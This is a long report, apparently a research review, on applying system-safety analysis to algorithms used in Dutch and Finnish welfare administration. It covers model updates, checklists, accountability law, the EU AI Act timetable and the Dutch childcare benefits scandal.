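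Delfos and colleagues also found four topics that would be expected from a system safety perspective but about which the interviewees said little or nothing. The first was explicit safety goals and constraints, such as the rule that a passenger train must not move with a door open. The second was systemic factors in design. Interviewees knew that social causes mattered but still treated biased data as something to repair in the model. In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), Delfos gives the example of police who record more crime where they patrol more. A model trained on those records repeats the pattern, although the problem lies in the recording. The third and fourth topics were safety control structures and the tendency of systems to drift toward higher risk.

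Interviews with twelve people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The last interviews yielded little new, so the researchers had probably heard the main concerns of this kind of professional, but caseworkers, suppliers and citizens were not in the sample and might have raised others. The four gaps are less well supported than the five categories. The interviewers asked broadly about "the risks" and ways to reduce them, and the interviewees were not experts in system safety, so some may have used safety constraints but called them something else. The labels also came from the theory that the study set out to support, and few answers could contradict that theory when the categories are as broad as "institutional factors" and "technical factors". Delfos and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning cannot show that systems theory is the best approach, and that other countries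 may differ.

Later evidence from outside the group supports parts of this account. The Dutch government auditors found suitable indicators in only two of eight organisations, which in effect means that goals were missing. In Finland, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia (2026), the office of the Parliamentary Ombudsman, reviewed a draft bill that would let software assess how urgently patients need care. It found the draft unclear about who would be responsible when a regional health authority buys the service from a private provider, or when the fault lies in the material the AI system uses. The review confirms the concern about shared responsibility, but as a legal opinion on a proposal, it does not show how often harm results.

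### Requirements and contracts

TU Delft advises agencies to decide, before they design a system, which accidents they want to prevent. In the fraud-detection example from the discussion of human review, the tool was right about almost 90 per cent of all cases, so it would come close to meeting an ordinary accuracy requirement, even though most of the people it flagged were innocent. If managers instead required that no more than half of the people under investigation be innocent, the agency would pass with the raised threshold and careful reviewers, when the share is 44 per cent, but fail with biased reviewers, when it is 61 per cent. This requirement therefore applies to the office as well as the software, and it gives caseworkers a goal they can understand.

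Managers also have to settle conflicts between requirements. The Dutch interviewees said that more complex models may be more accurate but harder to explain, and that there is no norm for when either quality is good enough. Openness about a fraud model may help people evade it. Privacy can hinder testing for discrimination, because an agency that leaves out data on gender cannot check whether its model treats women worse. If managers do not make these choices, developers will make them while writing code. *Diagnosing and Addressing Emergent Harms in the Design Process of Public AI* (Nouws, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues, 2023) traces some harms to such design choices and recommends asking who sets a system's purpose and which issues are kept out of discussion. It is a short workshop paper from the same Delft group and offers no new data.

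When an agency buys a system, the supplier knows less than the agency about how officials will use it, as one interviewee pointed out. The contract is the agency's main means of control. It should give the agency the right to test the system on the agency's own files and to be told the system's error rates, its known limits and the features that most affect its outputs. The agency has much less leverage to obtain these after signing.

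### Testing, training and time

An agency needs to know how a tool performs on its own population and when its own staff use it, because a supplier's test results describe only the supplier's data. A trial on past cases could have revealed that the Swiss employment service's algorithm made poor predictions before any caseworker saw them. Caseworkers also need the test results, because those who know that most flags are false will interpret a flag differently from those who have heard only the tool's overall accuracy.

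Training has to cover both the benefit rules and the software. Delfos and colleagues quote Leveson as saying that the skill and knowledge people need "almost always go up" when they supervise automation. This conflicts with the hope of saving money by hiring less experienced staff. It also means that managers cannot blame caseworkers for lacking knowledge that nobody specified. Agencies can insert files with known errors into training and record which ones caseworkers miss. They can also have caseworkers decide every tenth file without the tool's score. This maintains caseworkers' skills and lets the agency compare decisions made with and without the score, but caseworkers lose the tool's help on those files.

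Caseworkers need enough time to use what they have learned. If a proper check takes two hours, the 1,140 flags in the fraud example require 2,280 hours. An agency that budgets half of that is in effect deciding that caseworkers will skip the phone call to the citizen or leave flags unreviewed. Raising the threshold reduces the number of flags to 296, which require 592 hours. Managers should therefore set the threshold and staffing together, although data scientists often handle the threshold and personnel departments handle staffing.

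### What checklists do to attention

Agencies often respond to these demands with a checklist. People in four of the eleven Dutch interviews thought this could be dangerous, and one said that because of checklists "people stop thinking". People focus on the items on a list and can miss problems that aren't on it. Suppose a form has boxes for testing the model for bias, documenting it and consulting the privacy officer. The team can truthfully tick all three while caseworkers have eight minutes for each flag, because the form has no box for caseload. The completed form then makes it harder for a colleague with doubts to reopen the matter. Leveson warns of a "paperwork culture", in which people work on arguing on paper that a system is safe and neglect its actual safety.

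Yet a question on a standard form exposed the missing error figures for Avola. A list helps people remember steps they already know they should take, and it lets an outsider see which steps they skipped. It is much less useful against a hazard that nobody has thought of. Even STPA relies on a short list, its four types of unsafe control action, but analysts use that list to begin a search.

The wording of checklist items matters. Staff can simply answer yes to "Have you checked the quality of the data?", but they have to open the files to answer "In how many of the last 200 refusals was the decisive income record more than three months old?" The interviews record opinions about checklists and do not compare agencies that use them with agencies that do not. Delfos and colleagues call for tests of the alternatives.

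### When the supplier updates the model

A hazard analysis depends on assumptions about how the software behaves, and an update can change that behaviour without changing what the caseworker sees on screen. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 benefit cases a year, of which 600 have no current income record. Its analysts identified the hazard that officials might suspect people because of missing facts, so the agency installed a check that holds back any file with an empty income field until a caseworker has asked the citizen. The model scores the other 9,400 files and flags 1,000 of them.

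The supplier then delivers a version that fills empty income fields with estimates based on similar households. In the supplier's tests, it is more accurate than the old version. The agency's check still works as specified, but it no longer finds any empty fields, so it holds no files back. The new version flags 850 of the 9,400 complete files and 150 of the 600 incomplete ones. No component has failed, but a quarter of the people with missing records are now under suspicion, partly because of the estimated incomes.

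| Measure | Old version | New version | What a manager would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | Nothing has changed. |
| Share of complete files flagged | 10.6% | 9.0% | The tool has become more selective. |
| Files held back per year | 600 | 0 | The check has stopped protecting anyone. |
| Share of incomplete files flagged | 0% | 25% | The tool now flags people whose income is unknown. |

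The number of files held back each month gives the quickest warning. The agency normally holds back about 50. If such files arrive independently of one another, the standard deviation of the monthly count is about 7 (the square root of 50), so the count will very rarely fall by chance below 29, which is three standard deviations under the average. A month with none would be an unmistakable warning. To see the rise in flags among incomplete files, the agency would have to keep its own record of which fields were empty before the software filled them.

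Testing a new version before release would protect people better, because the agency could find faults before anyone came under suspicion. The agency can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of old files, including some with missing, outdated and contradictory facts. An official who knows the hazard analysis then examines every file whose result has changed. This works only if the contract requires the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version running until the agency approves the new one. This requirement is especially important for a language-model assistant on the supplier's own servers, since the supplier can replace the model without the agency installing anything.

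An agency without such monitoring will learn of the problem from complaints. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* criticises this reliance on the public, and points out that citizens' perspective is largely missing when administrations develop automated decisions. In the example, citizens would not know that the software had estimated their income, so their complaints could not identify the cause.

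### Blame and learning

Monitoring detects only what somebody thought to measure. For everything else, managers depend on staff to report what went wrong, including their own mistakes, but staff have reasons to keep quiet. One of the Dutch data scientists said that organisations that try hard to be transparent "will be punished most".

Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, examined this conflict by comparing safety research with two legislative proposals, Finland's draft rules on automated decisions and the draft EU AI Act. The paper draws partly on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who holds that an accident in a complex system needs many contributing factors, none of them sufficient alone. Punishing one official deals with one of these factors at most. Hirvonen also cites a study of British train companies in which a culture of blame made front-line staff reluctant to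 report incidents to their superiors. This evidence comes from transport and medicine, and Hirvonen considers it too early to base the accountability of officials directly on it.

Sanctions also have a stronger justification in government than in many other fields, because officials exercise public power and someone who is refused a benefit cannot apply to a competing state. *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä* (Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Finnish government, describes official accountability as a control on public power that ultimately strengthens citizens' trust. Without sanctions, a manager who knowingly puts a failing model into use risks little, even though households may lose their income because of its errors. Hirvonen adds that clear legal duties protect officials from unfair treatment by establishing what each person had to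 do.

Safety researchers would keep accountability but propose a compromise known as just culture, which protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. EU law on incident reporting in civil aviation follows this principle. Employers may not hold a report against the employee who made it, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. In a benefits agency, a caseworker who reports having misread 30 scores would face no penalty, while a manager who concealed a failed test would. Hirvonen sees no real contradiction between just culture and official accountability as long as criminal liability begins only at serious acts. The boundary will still cause disputes, because whoever judges whether a risk was obvious already knows the outcome.

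A reporting system should also accept reports of small errors. Hirvonen criticised the draft AI Act for requiring reports only of serious incidents and malfunctions, since software can do a little harm to many people. If a program wrongly deducts €15 from each of 4,000 households, the total loss is €60,000, but no single household's loss looks like an incident.

### What became of the Finnish rules

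Finland kept officials personally responsible. Its constitution allows anyone whose rights an official has unlawfully violated to demand that official's punishment, as well as damages. Parliament adopted a somewhat less detailed version of the draft rules that Hirvonen had studied, and it took effect on 1 May 2023.

*Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023) sets out the duties of agencies. An agency must appoint someone responsible for quality assurance and someone responsible for monitoring quality and handling errors. It must check an automated procedure before introducing it and again whenever it changes. If a change calls for a new assessment of the legal conditions, the agency must also make a new formal decision to adopt the system. If the agency discovers an error that could affect decisions, it must correct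 the error without delay and record the error, its consequences and the remedy. Public employees who are not civil servants face the same criminal liability for this work as civil servants do, except that a court cannot remove them from office.

The law thus combines sanctions with the records agencies need to learn from errors, and the two may interfere. The person responsible for handling errors may also be the one the error record incriminates. Agencies must publish their adoption decisions, but the law does not require them to publish error records, so one agency can easily repeat another's mistake.

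The agency with the updated fraud model needed this duty to check every change, but the law would not have applied to it. The companion act, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), covers decisions that no person reviews before they take effect. Software may decide a case only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already supplied that judgement. The software must also follow rules that people wrote in advance. According to Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), a decision by the justice ministry, this excludes AI systems that operate more or less autonomously. The strictest duties therefore apply to the simplest software but not to a learned risk score that a caseworker formally reviews.

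*Införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande vid skadeersättningar som grundar sig på statens skadeståndsansvar* (2026), from Finland's State Treasury (Statskontoret), illustrates how narrow a permitted system can be. Public guardians manage the finances of people who cannot do so themselves, and about 700 claims a year concern losses that guardians caused, such as collection fees on a bill they did not pay. The Treasury set 15 June 2026 as the date for software to start approving the simple claims. The software uses no AI, never refuses a claim and handles only claims that the guardians themselves submit. Automatic approval could still leave a client with too little money if a guardian understates the damage from their own mistake, because the software would approve the claim without any official seeing it.

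Finland has not yet decided who should answer for decisions that involve AI. The justice ministry is studying the legal conditions until the end of 2027. Amnesty (2026) reports that a separate draft law, on AI systems that advise citizens, would make agencies name the people responsible for quality and risk management. Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia cites parliamentary committees that want accountability to have real consequences but reject assigning it artificially, for instance by making one official liable for whatever an AI system produces. An official could fairly answer for narrower duties, such as testing the model on the agency's own files, giving caseworkers time to check its output and acting when the number of files held back drops to zero.

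## Interventions by lawmakers, ministries and supervisors

An agency's managers can lengthen hearings or raise a fraud threshold only within limits that others set. Parliament decides who is entitled to a benefit, a ministry pays for the staff, and supervisors choose which practices to examine. These bodies are controllers too. Observability is the hardest of the four conditions for control for them to meet, because a wrong decision about one household usually reaches them, if at all, as a fraction of a percentage in an annual report.

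### How laws, budgets and targets act on an agency

When software carries out a statute that leaves a word such as "income" undefined, a developer has to choose a meaning, and the program applies it to every case. *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* points out that courts can review published policy rules but cannot directly review the decision rules inside the software.

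A budget is also a control, though a less visible one. A ministry that cuts an agency's staff by a tenth rarely specifies which checks to drop, so managers choose. They may well drop work that nobody will miss for a while, such as re-examining a sample of old decisions.

Fraud targets are risky because they are set before anyone knows how much fraud there is. If a ministry expects €10 million a year from fraud cases worth €5,000 on average, the agency needs 2,000 cases. If investigators can prove only 1,200, the easiest way to reach the target is to treat 800 people's mistakes on a form as deliberate.

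Under a data-sharing mandate, an agency must rely on facts that another agency recorded. Citizens no longer have to send the same payslip twice, but the agency that decides the claim does not control the quality of the record. Supervisors can correct some of these problems if they have the power to demand documents and order changes.

The table sketches what the people who set each control might hear back. The first row follows *Ripple Effects*, and the others are illustrations.

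| Control | What it determines | Feedback to those who set it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Who is entitled to what | Evaluations of that one law | Its combined effect with other laws |
| Budget | Staff and time per case | Spending and waiting times | Checks that staff no longer make |
| Fraud target | Which cases get attention | Money recovered | People wrongly accused |
| Data-sharing mandate | Whose records count | Savings and number of exchanges | Records that mean something else to the recipient |
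| Supervisory power | Which practices must change | Inspection findings | Practices that nobody inspected |

Feedback can take years to change anything. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that in the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority spent several years wrongly treating parents as deliberate fraudsters.

### Mapping Dutch social security

*Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) extends hazard analysis from one organisation to a network of them. It covers two national agencies, the Employee Insurance Agency (UWV) and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which carry out much of Dutch social security together with the municipalities. The study builds on Segeren's master's thesis, *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (2024).

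Segeren wrote the thesis as an intern at the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, and later took a job in its algorithm department, which appears in the analysis. The thesis lists eight interviews with people from bodies such as the National Ombudsman, Amnesty and the Court of Audit. One interviewee worked at UWV and none at SVB. The study therefore covers watchdogs' views of the system better than daily work inside the agencies.

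The researchers began with an actor analysis, a method from policy studies that maps who has a stake in a problem, what they want and what they can do about it. It has six steps:

1. State the problem, in this case that algorithms in social security can harm citizens.
2. List everyone involved.
3. Chart the formal relations between them.
4. Describe each actor's interests, aims, perceptions and resources.
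5. Work out who depends on whom, and who has power or interest but not both.
6. Return to the problem and restate it in light of the findings.

The analysis showed that some of the most committed actors had the least power. Interest groups and the AP's algorithm department, which coordinates other supervisors, relied on informal influence. The supervisors already met regularly, as did the agencies, so the problem was a lack of formal powers rather than too little contact.

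The researchers then used these results in STPA. They took the losses from the actor analysis and interviews, and used the chart of relations to draw a control structure that spans several organisations, in addition to separate diagrams for UWV and SVB. The table shows the six losses and which of the three hazards can lead to each.

| Loss | Flawed logic in the algorithm | Flawed information in the algorithm | Citizen misunderstands the algorithm's role |
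|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen wrongly uses a benefit, by accident or on purpose | | Yes | Yes |
| A citizen does not use a benefit they are entitled to | | | Yes |
| The agency sets the benefit at the wrong amount | Yes | Yes | |
| A citizen undergoes unjust or disproportionate investigations or measures | Yes | Yes | |
| A citizen does not get efficient help | Yes | | |
| A citizen cannot exercise their rights | | | Yes |

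Unlike the published Avola analysis, this list includes payments to people who are not entitled to them. The hazards are very broad, and flawed logic is arguably a cause rather than a hazard, as is opacity in the Avola analysis. The researchers did not write safety constraints, which proved difficult at this scale.

Unsafe control actions can be sorted into three groups by where they arise. In the decision process itself, an official or a program may miscalculate a benefit or open an unjustified investigation. Within the agency, managers may give poor instructions, or developers may fail to monitor a model. Outside the agency, another body may automatically send wrong data, or politicians may pass a law that is hard to carry out safely. Including this last group matters because a study of a single office would usually take the law as given.

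The researchers then developed three loss scenarios. In one, flawed logic enters the software, for example in the criteria for selecting people to investigate or in the categories for disabled people's ability to work. Managers miss the flaw because they watch only a few performance indicators, which they chose under pressure to be efficient. Contact with citizens and staff could reveal the flaw. One of the two agencies has a formal group of managers who discuss its algorithms, while the other holds workshops where employees from different divisions raise problems.

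Another scenario starts with wrong, late or misunderstood data from a different organisation. Politicians have encouraged agencies to link their databases, and complicated benefit rules make the effects of each link hard to foresee. The researchers recommend common definitions and a map of which systems and policies depend on one another.

In the remaining scenario, citizens do not know whether an algorithm played a part in a decision, so they cannot tell what to contest. Supervisors could build that knowledge for them, but they had limited money, staff and powers.

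All three scenarios lead back to something that ministers or parliament control. The main benefit of adding actor analysis is that it shows who could make a change and whether they have a reason to. But the researchers did not run STPA without it for comparison, trace the scenarios through real cases, or estimate how often each occurs. Their recommendation that policymakers give supervisors enough means is reasonable, though it comes from research done at a supervisor.

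### Four conflicts of duty

Segeren and colleagues found that the agencies had conflicting duties, which they call "double binds":

- They need algorithms to carry out policy efficiently, but must also keep those algorithms from harming citizens.
- They must treat people with care, but politicians push them to standardise and automate.
- They must serve citizens, but also investigate the same citizens for fraud.
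- They must find solutions that fit individuals, but also treat everyone equally.

Service and enforcement can conflict when, for example, a recipient calls to ask whether weekend work counts as income. An official who sees the call as a request for help explains the rule and corrects the record, but one who must meet a fraud target may treat it as the start of an investigation. If people learn that asking a question can get them investigated, they will stop asking, and the agency will have less accurate information about recipients.

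When lawmakers leave such conflicts unresolved, managers and caseworkers settle them case by case, and their choices follow the political mood. Parliament could settle part of one of them by barring agencies from using a citizen's own question as grounds for a fraud investigation, though some fraud would then go unpunished. The conflict between individual treatment and equality is harder to settle in a statute, because any rule precise enough to guarantee equal treatment will fit some households badly.

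### Harm that arises between agencies

UWV, SVB and the municipalities exchange data automatically through a network called SUWInet. Two agencies can hold correct records and still cause a wrong decision. Suppose one agency records that someone earned €18,000 this year, and another divides this by twelve to get a monthly income of €1,500. If the person earned €3,000 a month until June and nothing since, the second agency will refuse help to someone with no income.

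Links between databases also spread a mistake quickly. *Ripple Effects* describes the case of a Dutch woman whose Canadian partner's five-year-old son came to live with them. They applied for his residence permit, but the police visited an old address, found nobody and had the procedure stopped. The immigration service then entered "code 98" in the municipal register, which marked the boy as being in the country illegally. Other agencies saw the code too. The woman's rent subsidy stopped at once, because the law denies it to people who house someone without a permit. The family was €500 a month short for five years. A rule requiring a phone call to the household before stopping the subsidy might have prevented much of this.

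The best-documented example in the thesis is the Wajong, a benefit for people who became ill or disabled when young. A new version of the law took effect on 1 January 2021 and was meant to ensure that recipients who worked more kept at least 30 cents of each extra euro. For people whose employers paid them a reduced wage, it also lowered the share of that wage that counted against the benefit. But the rules did not restrict "income" to those wages, so the agency also applied the concession to other income, such as unemployment benefit.

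It took about half a year to discover the errors. UWV and the social affairs ministry found that about 400 people had received too little and 300 too much. Parliament changed the law from January 2022, and those who had received too much could keep the money. But the extra income could reduce their rent and healthcare allowances, which the Tax Administration handles, or force them to repay part of those allowances.

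The promise of 30 cents had a similar weakness, because it covered only one law. Someone who earns an extra €100 and keeps €30 under the Wajong, but loses €15 of rent allowance and €8 of healthcare allowance, is left with only €7. One recipient said that starting a 25-hour working week had raised their income by only €9. Recipients also described giving up their rent allowance because they kept having to pay it back.

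Repayments can also overlap, even when each agency applies its own law correctly. If UWV reclaims a benefit that the Tax Administration has already taxed, the citizen has paid tax on money they must repay, and gets that tax back only after the annual tax return.

The thesis relies on thirteen interviews, only three of them with people identified as Wajong recipients, so it does not show how common these experiences are. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of the implementation and impact of the employee incapacity insurance scheme* (2024) provides some independent support. It describes a woman whom UWV ordered to repay €5,000 in incapacity benefit. Because of the overpayment, she had already had to repay part of her survivor's benefit, and the Tax Administration wanted tax on both.

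In a profile by TU Delft, Dobbe warns that people are at risk when one organisation, such as the Tax Administration, changes its algorithm without checking the effect on benefits that UWV or SVB administers. The Wajong case supports the general point, but there a change in the law affected the Tax Administration's allowances through UWV's benefit. To find this effect, somebody would have had to calculate the total income of sample households under all the laws together before parliament voted. Testing the algorithm against the statute would not have revealed it.

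The thesis proposes making the social affairs ministry responsible for a single constraint: no citizen's income may fall below the legal minimum for their household. The ministry would check incomes every month and decide which agency may reclaim money first. The proposal is rudimentary, as the thesis acknowledges. The social affairs ministry would need new authority over the Tax Administration, which answers to the finance ministry. Monthly checks would also require a more complete file on each citizen, and an error in that file would affect all of the citizen's benefits at once.

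### Drift under pressure for efficiency

Since the 1990s, Dutch politicians have urged agencies to work more efficiently, pursue fraud and exchange data. Segeren and colleagues describe a strong focus on efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s, which contributed to the childcare benefits scandal. By the early 2020s, the scandal had shifted attention to carefulness and service. More recently, efficiency has become a priority again, and its supporters point to AI innovation and staff shortages.

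Safety can decline under such pressure without anyone deciding to lower it. The agency in the earlier example spends an hour on each hearing before it stops a benefit. If the ministry cuts the hearing budget by 5 per cent a year for four years while the number of hearings stays the same, officials will have about 49 minutes for each. Each cut removes roughly three minutes and looks harmless compared with the year before. Parliament will see the savings in the next budget but may not learn of a rise in wrongful stops for years.

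The Dutch history only partly fits Rasmussen's account of eroding defences. He described a steady movement towards danger, whereas Dutch politics moved back towards caution after a disaster and then partly reversed course. One such swing does not establish a pattern, and accounts of the 2010s are written with hindsight.

Supervision is also a defence that can erode. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the AP will receive €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million (about 5 per cent) less than in 2026. A single cut does not prove drift, but this one comes as new duties for public bodies approach.

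Lawmakers could make gradual decline visible by comparing each year's safeguards with a fixed starting point instead of the previous year's. In the example, an agency would have to report to parliament when hearings fall below 55 minutes. With annual cuts of 5 per cent, it would have to report after the second cut.

### Openings for arbitrary use of power

Lawyers have their own reason to worry about officials and designers whom nobody checks, since a main purpose of the rule of law is to limit arbitrary use of power. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, connect this idea to system safety by treating every opening for arbitrary conduct as a hazard. They draw four forms of such conduct from legal theory:

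- Someone decides according to their own will, without a basis in rules or good arguments.
- The people affected cannot take part in the decision or contest it.
- They cannot predict or understand how officials use their power.
- The decision is unfair in the concrete situation.

An official may use a risk score to justify a decision they had already made. A developer who simplifies a vague statute to write it into software also imposes a personal reading of the law, and does so on far more people. An analyst therefore has to examine the design process as well as the official's conduct.

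The main example is DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Until 2015, students who lived with their parents received less than those who lived on their own, so some had a reason to register a false address. An algorithm first selected suspects, five officials narrowed the selection, and outside firms visited the students' homes. Students could file an objection with DUO and then go to court.

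In 2023, it emerged that the system had discriminated. Lawyers had noticed that many of the accused students had a migration background, and courts annulled most of these accusations. DUO had never tested its system for bias, and the five officials had not corrected it. The courts could undo wrong accusations against individual students, but nobody used the rulings to investigate the selection until lawyers and journalists made the connection.

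Nouws and Dobbe recommend that designers first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely, and finally limit the damage. In DUO's case, only parliament could have taken the first step, by paying all students the same grant so that nobody gained from a false address. This would have cost more or left less for students who paid rent. To make discrimination less likely, DUO could have chosen whom to check at random, although it would have caught fewer false addresses if the algorithm had any predictive value. To limit the damage, DUO could have waited for the outcome of an appeal before reclaiming money.

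The chapter develops a concept and does not include a full hazard analysis of DUO. A simple comparison between the selected students and all grant recipients would probably have exposed the bias. System safety adds the requirement that somebody receive such results and have the power to send the system back for redesign.

### What the AI Act requires of public bodies

Apart from human oversight, the EU's AI Act gives public bodies several duties when they use high-risk systems. They must monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people that it helps to make decisions about them. They must also register their use of it in an EU database. Article 27 requires an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights before its first use. The assessment must cover:

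- how, how long and how often the body will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

The body must send the results to the authority that enforces the Act.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the dates for public bodies are now:

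| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk system for benefits, first used on or after 2 December 2027 | The duties apply from the start. |
| System already in use, with a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 | The duties apply once the design changes. |
| System already in use, without such a change | The public body must comply by 2 August 2030. |

An agency that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply. A significant update by the supplier might bring that date forward, but people will disagree about which updates are significant. In *AP waarschuwt*, Monterie (2026) reports that the AP has told organisations to start preparing for the assessment now.

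The amendment also makes the assessment easier to complete. A public body may refer to parts of its existing data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will produce a questionnaire, which may include an automated tool. This avoids duplicate work but could encourage thin answers like those the municipality gave about Avola's errors. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI is also weaker. Organisations must take measures to support staff knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

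Public bodies that use high-risk systems may now also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, which could help to prevent a repeat of the DUO case. They may do so only when strictly necessary, under conditions that include tight access controls and deleting the data afterwards. The provision does not require them to test for bias.

A larger gap is that each body assesses only its own use of a single system. UWV could describe every risk of its Wajong software without examining the Tax Administration's allowances. Simple rule-based software may also fall outside the Act. National lawmakers would have to require a joint assessment to cover harm that arises between agencies.

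### The powers of the Dutch supervisor

The AP has two roles with different powers. As the data protection authority, it can investigate public bodies, order them to change or stop their use of personal data, and fine them. Its algorithm department studies risks across sectors and coordinates other supervisors. In 2024, Segeren found that the department had no formal powers of its own and had to rely on persuasion and its partners' powers. The AP has advised the government to give it a formal coordinating role under the AI Act, shared with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure.

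The high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so for now the AP's strongest power over a benefits agency's risk score comes from data protection law. Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026) reports that the AP, applying this law, concluded in November 2026 that the Tax Administration failed on ten of the twelve points checked. The Tax Administration could not demonstrate meaningful human involvement in decisions that used algorithms, did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection, and lacked sufficient systems for recording who viewed which data. The findings come from a supervisor with access to the organisation, years after the childcare benefits scandal, but they do not show how many people were harmed.

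Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, will also be able to obtain documents through the authority that enforces the Act. If necessary, that authority must request them from the supplier or the public body. This would give these bodies evidence that Avola's critics lacked, provided the documents contain more than general assurances.

### A comparison with Canada

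In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees public spending, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal instruction to federal departments. Before using a system, a department must answer a scored questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and must publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as expert review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

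For decisions about benefits, the directive has two advantages over the AI Act. It covers software that only assists an official, including simple rule engines, so it would probably cover a tool like Avola. Its requirements also increase in steps, while the Act mostly separates high-risk systems from the rest. However, departments score their own systems, and the Treasury Board, which enforces the directive, is part of the government that wants the savings. The directive also binds only federal departments, while the provinces run most social assistance.

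## How failures pass between levels: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the Tax Administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. In Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from more than 400,000 current and former benefit recipients using a calculation that had no legal basis. Laws, political pressure, office routines and software contributed to both failures, and officials at one level treated mistakes made at another as facts. The Dutch authority used risk models trained on past cases, while Robodebt used simple arithmetic. Comparing them helps to show which failures depend on machine learning.

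### What happened to the Dutch parents

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

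Pressure to pursue fraud grew in 2013, when journalists revealed that gangs were helping Bulgarians to claim Dutch benefits unlawfully. *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024) quotes the responsible state secretary, Frans Weekers, as telling parliament that the good would suffer along with the bad, but the thesis takes this remark from Wikipedia. The Tax Administration set up a team to investigate childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. In some of these investigations, it stopped parents' benefits simply because they used a suspect agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one such group of parents in 2017.

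A risk model scored applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model could bring a family under suspicion, but officials chose which childcare agencies to investigate, stopped the payments and decided which parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The courts' reading of the law determined the size of the debt. A more accurate model would have spared some families an investigation, but a family missing €500 in receipts could still have faced an unfair debt of €10,000.

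In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the Tax Administration. The government resigned the following month.

### Late and partly misdirected compensation

Recognised victims receive a standard payment of €30,000 and can claim more for greater losses. The government had recognised more than 40,000 parents by 2025, but that total may be far too high. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the work and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 or more each, these payments total at least €600 million,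 which the ministry will not reclaim.

According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings about this, which made genuine victims wait longer for help. As in the original scandal, the compensation scheme misclassified people, though this time in their favour, and those who could have corrected it did not act on the warnings.

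The government's progress letter for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), states that officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases. Most of the remaining delay is in handling objections to those assessments and claims for additional losses. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that one foundation handles about 300 claims a month but needs to handle at least 675.

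The rules are also still changing. A bill of October 2026 would clarify which steps municipalities and parents must take and by when (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). On 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The ruling could encourage other families to sue.

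### The Delft analysis

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a short 2025 conference paper by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, applies STPA to the Tax Administration's core processes at the time of the scandal. Enbergs's thesis, which Dobbe supervised, contains the longer analysis. Both focus on FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening), a database in which the Tax Administration recorded possible signs of fraud from 2013 until it switched the system off in 2020.

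Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is a separate method for investigating past accidents. Investigators use it to examine why people acted as they did, given what they knew at the time. Enbergs considered CAST but chose STPA, because the aim was to design safeguards for other systems and others had already studied the scandal at length. That choice is sensible for design, but it means the thesis identifies conditions that could cause harm without tracing individual families' cases to establish which of those conditions did.

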